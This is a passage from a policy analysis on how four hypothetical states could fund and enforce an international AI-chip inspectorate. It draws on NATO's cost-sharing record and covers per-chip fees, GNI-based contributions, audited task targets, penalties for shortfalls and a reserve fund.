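Under the plan, companies that run the large data centres pay for the resident inspectors through a fee per chip, and governments split the remaining €360 million in proportion to their gross national income (GNI).

| Member | Government contribution | Company fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €180m | €168m | €348m |
| B | €120m | €48m | €168m |
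| C | €48m | €19m | €67m |
| D | €12m | €5m | €17m |

The case for the fee comes from *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, which argues that frontier companies should bear the cost of verification because they create the risk and profit from the products. The inspectorate collects the fee and chooses the inspectors. At €24 per chip, the fee is too small to drive a company abroad. Governments pay for whatever serves the whole group, including the search for undeclared chips. Where the state owns the data centres, the fee is a second government contribution.

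A still pays 58 percent of the total and may ask for more influence in return. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) shows how much influence a large contributor could get. It proposes a project to build advanced AI, rather than police it, whose founding members would invest in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could decide most matters alone, although major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Under those rules, A could decide alone which of its own data centres the inspectors visit. The financing plan therefore gives each member one vote and settles inspections, audits and shortfalls by NATO's rule of "consensus minus one", so A could not block a visit to its own sites by itself. D could still protect A by also voting against the visit.

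Members will also ask for credit for money they have already spent. In April 2026, Rutte proposed to NATO ambassadors that members give Ukraine aid worth 0.25 percent of GDP, according to UNITED24 Media's *NATO chief pushes GDP-based Ukraine aid formula* (2026). France and Britain resisted, and some members wanted any new funding model to take into account their contributions to a €90 billion European credit package. A and B, whose intelligence services already watch foreign data centres, would both want to deduct the cost from their contributions. The plan allows no deductions and accepts only cash, because the members would never agree on what an intelligence report is worth.

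The members set binding ceilings for three years at a time. NATO plans further ahead. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO approves 27 billion euros for fuel infrastructure* (2026) reports that NATO's latest plan runs from 2027 to 2031, but its members usually commit only to the first year. If the four cannot agree on the next three-year period, the last ceiling rises by 5 percent a year until they do. Without this rule, a member that wanted weaker inspections could block agreement and keep the ceiling fixed while the number of chips grew.

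### What to pool and what to leave to each state

| Task | Who pays | NATO experience behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors and the chip register | Company fees and the pool | In 1960 small members paid more than their share of the infrastructure programme but spent little on their own forces |
| Developing monitoring equipment | The pool | Voluntary payments for Ukraine's weapons were uneven, since non-payers benefit too |
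| Laboratory for testing new models | Willing members, by the hour | The tanker fleet, where hours determine both cost and use |
| Satellites watching non-members | Willing members buy them and the pool runs them | The AWACS radar aircraft |
| Finding clusters, policing, export controls | Each member at home | Members argued for decades about self-help because the treaty never measured it |
| Sanctions and force | Each member decides | Article 5 leaves the response to each government |

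The pool funds equipment development even though A and B would probably pay for it alone. A willing group would be faster, but a member can withdraw, as the United States did from the E-7 purchase. Under this plan the inspectorate owns the designs, so a member that leaves cannot take them with it.

The testing laboratory suits a willing group because the members that pay can share it and give no hours to those that do not. C and D have few experts of their own and could buy a few hundred hours a year, while A and B would test their models at home. Satellites are different, because a warning about a secret data centre outside the four countries helps everyone. If only the owners paid, the states that joined first would bear the cost of watching non-members.

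Domestic searches are a weakest-link task, where A's money cannot make up for D's neglect. Part of the €120 million for small clusters therefore goes to training and equipping D's inspectors. The 1966 model predicts that D will respond by cutting its own spending, and the grant ends if it does.

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* similarly divides responsibility between a common body and its member states. An international organisation would hold most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities and could cut off access to it. Individual states would keep their own means of stopping dangerous work, from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. The split is meant to prevent either side from gaining too much power. It also saves money, because the common budget doesn't have to pay for armed forces that A and B maintain anyway.

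### A national target in money and in tasks

The work that each member does at home needs a target. The money version reads as follows.

*By 2030 each member will spend at least 0.002 percent of its GNI every year on finding, registering and policing AI chips on its territory.*

This comes to €600 million for A, €400 million for B, €160 million for C and €40 million for D. The total is €1.2 billion, twice the joint budget. The easiest way for a government to game the target is to relabel existing police and customs spending as AI enforcement. It can also buy expensive equipment that doesn't help detect violations.

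A member already above the minimum can cut its spending without breaking the rule. NATO's 2014 pledge had this weakness. Because the United States met the 2 percent guideline, the promise to halt falling budgets did not apply to it, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out. By the American definition, its spending had dropped from 4.7 percent of GDP in 2010 to 3.5 percent in 2014, and existing law would have taken it to 2.6 percent by 2020. (President Trump made a similar argument in 2025, when he said that the United States should be excused from the new 5 percent goal because it was "there already", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO members sign up for more spending*.)

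Under the money version, member A, which has the most work, would also spend the least per chip on its territory, at €86 compared with €200 for each of the other three.

The task version avoids that problem.

*Every year each member will register at least 95 percent of the AI chips on its territory, check how every registered cluster is used, and admit inspectors within 48 hours of a request.*

The obvious way for C to inflate its score is to look less hard for unregistered chips. If C registers only 500,000 of its 800,000 chips, it can check every registered cluster and report a perfect score. The plan therefore takes the total number of chips from manufacturers' and exporters' delivery records, which C does not control. Owners could also avoid registration by splitting a cluster into groups of fewer than 16 chips, the registration threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

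Members will also point to whatever they do well. NATO's reviews mark each country's capabilities in green, yellow or red. One diplomat called the results "a sea of red", according to Antena 3's *De ce le cere Pentagonul europenilor să se înarmeze mai repede*, a Romanian report that draws on the Financial Times. Some allies responded by naming the areas where they met or exceeded their targets. Under the plan, a good result on one task cannot make up for a bad one on another.

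Even a 95 percent standard may be too lenient. The remaining 5 percent of A's chips is 350,000, enough for 350 clusters of 1,000, each able to carry out a banned training run. An army with 95 percent of its planned brigades is in good shape, but a single hidden cluster can defeat an AI agreement. Under the plan, any unregistered cluster of 1,000 chips or more therefore also counts as a failure, whatever the percentage.

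The dispute over NATO's 2 percent target also applies to financing AI enforcement. CSIS's *From Burden Sharing to Responsibility Sharing* supports keeping the target because it has arguably raised European spending, while the Atlantic Council's *Rethinking the NATO burden-sharing debate* criticizes the number for becoming almost "totemic" as the measure of an ally's worth.

For AI, the binding target should be the one based on tasks rather than spending. NATO needs a spending figure partly because its capability targets are secret and take years to meet. A chip register can be running within months, and the inspectorate can publish each member's score without naming the sites. Members would still report their spending, because a sudden budget cut is an early sign that the register will get worse.

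### Reporting and shortfalls

Three NATO members counted as reaching 2 percent for 2025 later turned out to have missed it. Under the plan, only audited payments count.

Each member reports by the end of June what it actually paid in the previous calendar year. The inspectorate's auditors check the accounts and publish the result by December. Members may publish their plans for later years, but the inspectorate prints these in a separate table and never counts them toward a target. The inspectorate divides spending by average GNI over the previous two years and does not reopen old results when statisticians revise the figures. It records a zero for any member that sends no accounts.

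This depends on having enough auditors. NATO has left many of its audit posts vacant, so the plan sets aside €6 million a year for 40 auditors, and members cannot spend this money on anything else.

When a member misses a target, the response goes through four steps.

1. The inspectorate publishes the shortfall, and the member has 90 days to explain it.
2. If the member lacks staff or equipment, the inspectorate offers help for up to a year.
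3. If the gap remains, the inspectorate does the missing work and bills the member for the cost plus a quarter. For a task that costs €10 million in D, the bill is €12.5 million, about as much as D's government pays into the pool each year.
4. If the member refuses the inspectors or the bill, the others stop exporting advanced AI chips to it until it accepts.

NATO has no equivalent of the last two steps. Unlike the American threat to withhold dues, those steps penalise the member responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes access to advanced chips as a key incentive for joining each of the four institutions it discusses. An export ban would seriously hurt C or D, which have to buy most of their chips from abroad, but might have little effect on A.

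### If the largest payer withholds its share

Suppose A's government stops paying in the fifth year because it thinks B is hiding something, or because a new president dislikes the agreement. If the others make up the difference, how much more each one pays depends on the formula.

| Basis for the bills | A withholds | Increase in the others' bills |
|---|---|---|
| GNI | €300m | 100% |
| GNI, with A limited to 25% | €150m | 33% |
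| Computing power | €420m | 233% |
| The plan, if only A's government stops paying | €180m | 71% |
| The plan, if A also stops its companies paying | €348m | 138% |

As the table shows, the less A pays, the less harm it can do by stopping. This is the best argument for limiting the largest share, although the limit looked unfair to B earlier. Under the plan, the others could still afford the worst of these cases. B would owe another €232 million a year, about 0.001 percent of its income, and would probably pay it willingly as long as its inspectors could still enter A's 140 data centres. Spying on them would cost more, and B would learn less.

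If payments stop, replacing the money still takes time, because three governments would have to get extra funds through their parliaments. The plan therefore includes a reserve of €300 million, half a year's budget, which the members build up over the first three years. If the reserve runs out, the inspectorate cuts equipment development first and resident inspectors last.

The other three countries also need a way to respond if A stops paying. Stopping chip exports won't sway A, but A does want to know what happens in their 60 large data centres. After 12 months without payment, the inspectorate stops sending A its detailed reports. It still warns A of any suspected breach, because a late warning would hurt everyone. This applies the lesson of the tanker fleet, that people pay more reliably for something they can lose. The risk is that A, with less information, becomes more suspicious and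 leaves.

A's duty to admit inspectors does not depend on anyone's payments, including its own. Otherwise, A could cite a budget dispute as a reason to refuse them. Withdrawing money is also the least damaging thing A can do. The Congressional Research Service reports that planned American troop cuts in 2026 led officials in some European countries to question US reliability, while NATO's common budgets kept growing that year. No financing rule can stop A from recalling its engineers or ending its sharing of satellite images, and either step could leave a fully funded inspectorate unable to do its job.

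### If a member relabels old spending

Suppose C must spend €160 million under the money target and reports €170 million. The auditors ask for a breakdown.

| Item | C reports | Auditors accept |
|---|---|---|
| New chip inspectors and equipment | €70m | €70m |
| Cybercrime police, who spend 5% of their time on AI chips | €60m | €3m |
| Export licensing office, a quarter of whose cases involve AI chips | €40m | €10m |
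| Total | €170m | €83m |

C has spent about half of what it promised. NATO could not do this calculation for the related-spending part of its 5 percent pledge because its leaders never defined the category. The Atlantic Council's *NATO's spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting* (2025) proposes a shared taxonomy and a strict rule against relabelling, under which strengthening a bridge for tanks would count but the full cost of a new high-speed railway would not. C's auditors apply the same idea by counting only the part of each police officer's time spent on chips.

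Someone has to estimate that part, and C's interior ministry knows more about its officers' work than any auditor. C might claim 15 percent instead of 5, which would add €6 million. The rule reduces the amount in dispute from €87 million to a few million.

Relabelling the €87 million improves C's headline figure but does not help it meet the task target, which is the binding one. The auditors also check how many chips C has registered. Delivery records show 800,000, but the register lists 500,000. Some of the missing chips may have broken or gone abroad, and C has 90 days to account for them. If it cannot, the inspectorate searches for them at C's expense.

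C could also have registered 99 percent of its chips while spending only €83 million. It would then be doing what Spain says it does in NATO, delivering what its allies asked for with less money. Unlike Spain's allies, C's allies could check the claim, and they would have no good reason to ask for more money.

### Whether NATO is a good model

Few writers have applied NATO's experience to AI enforcement, and none seems to have used its funding record. Those who connect NATO with AI usually write about other subjects. Anderson and Rasser, for example, argue in *NATO may be Europe’s best bet for tech at scale* that Europe should use the alliance to expand its AI industry.

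The most direct treatment of the NATO comparison, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), argues against it. The paper, from the same institute as the draft treaty, says that mutual defence agreements such as NATO exist to deter threats, while a coalition exists to defeat one. It argues that some companies and governments would expect so much wealth and power from superintelligence that no threat of retaliation would stop them, so the others would have to make it impossible to build. It instead compares this effort to wartime coalitions of rivals, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Hitler, or the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan.

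This explains better than NATO's history does why A and B might sign at all. It also suggests that they could pay a great deal if they were frightened enough, since the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of GDP at its peak. The hypothetical plan, including its national targets, costs 0.003 percent of the members' income.

But wartime coalitions are a poor guide to funding an inspectorate for 15 years or more. MIRI itself says that coalitions last only as long as the threat, and that a halt to AI development might have to last for decades. The alliance with the Soviet Union broke up within a few years of Hitler's defeat. NATO has shared its costs for more than 70 years, despite several disputes about who was paying too little. MIRI also concedes that readers could object that the AI threat is not clear or external, or that nobody can really defeat it.

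Most of the literature starts from nuclear precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics of the IAEA as a model cite its trouble with enforcement and the lack of shared alarm about AI like that which followed Hiroshima. *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new bodies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical sector-specific rules. The same warning applies to using NATO as a model. A plan with an inspectorate, a GNI formula and a reserve fund may look more achievable than it is, because its budget can balance on paper even if no state wants to join.

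A looser model would need hardly any common money. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance without a formal treaty. In an AI version, companies that rent out computing power would play the role of banks, but an organisation with its own chips could avoid them. Peer review also works only if governments broadly want to comply, and A and B do not trust each other to do so.

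NATO is a better model if the agreement leaves a rival out. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI wants the United States and its allies to "prevent and deter" superintelligence anywhere in the world, starting with bilateral agreements. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) criticises relying on democracies alone. In the example, A, C and D could form such an alliance without B. They would trust one another more, could share one set of inspectors and, like NATO's members, would face an outside rival. But their inspectors could not reach B's 2 million chips, which are enough for 2,000 clusters of 1,000.
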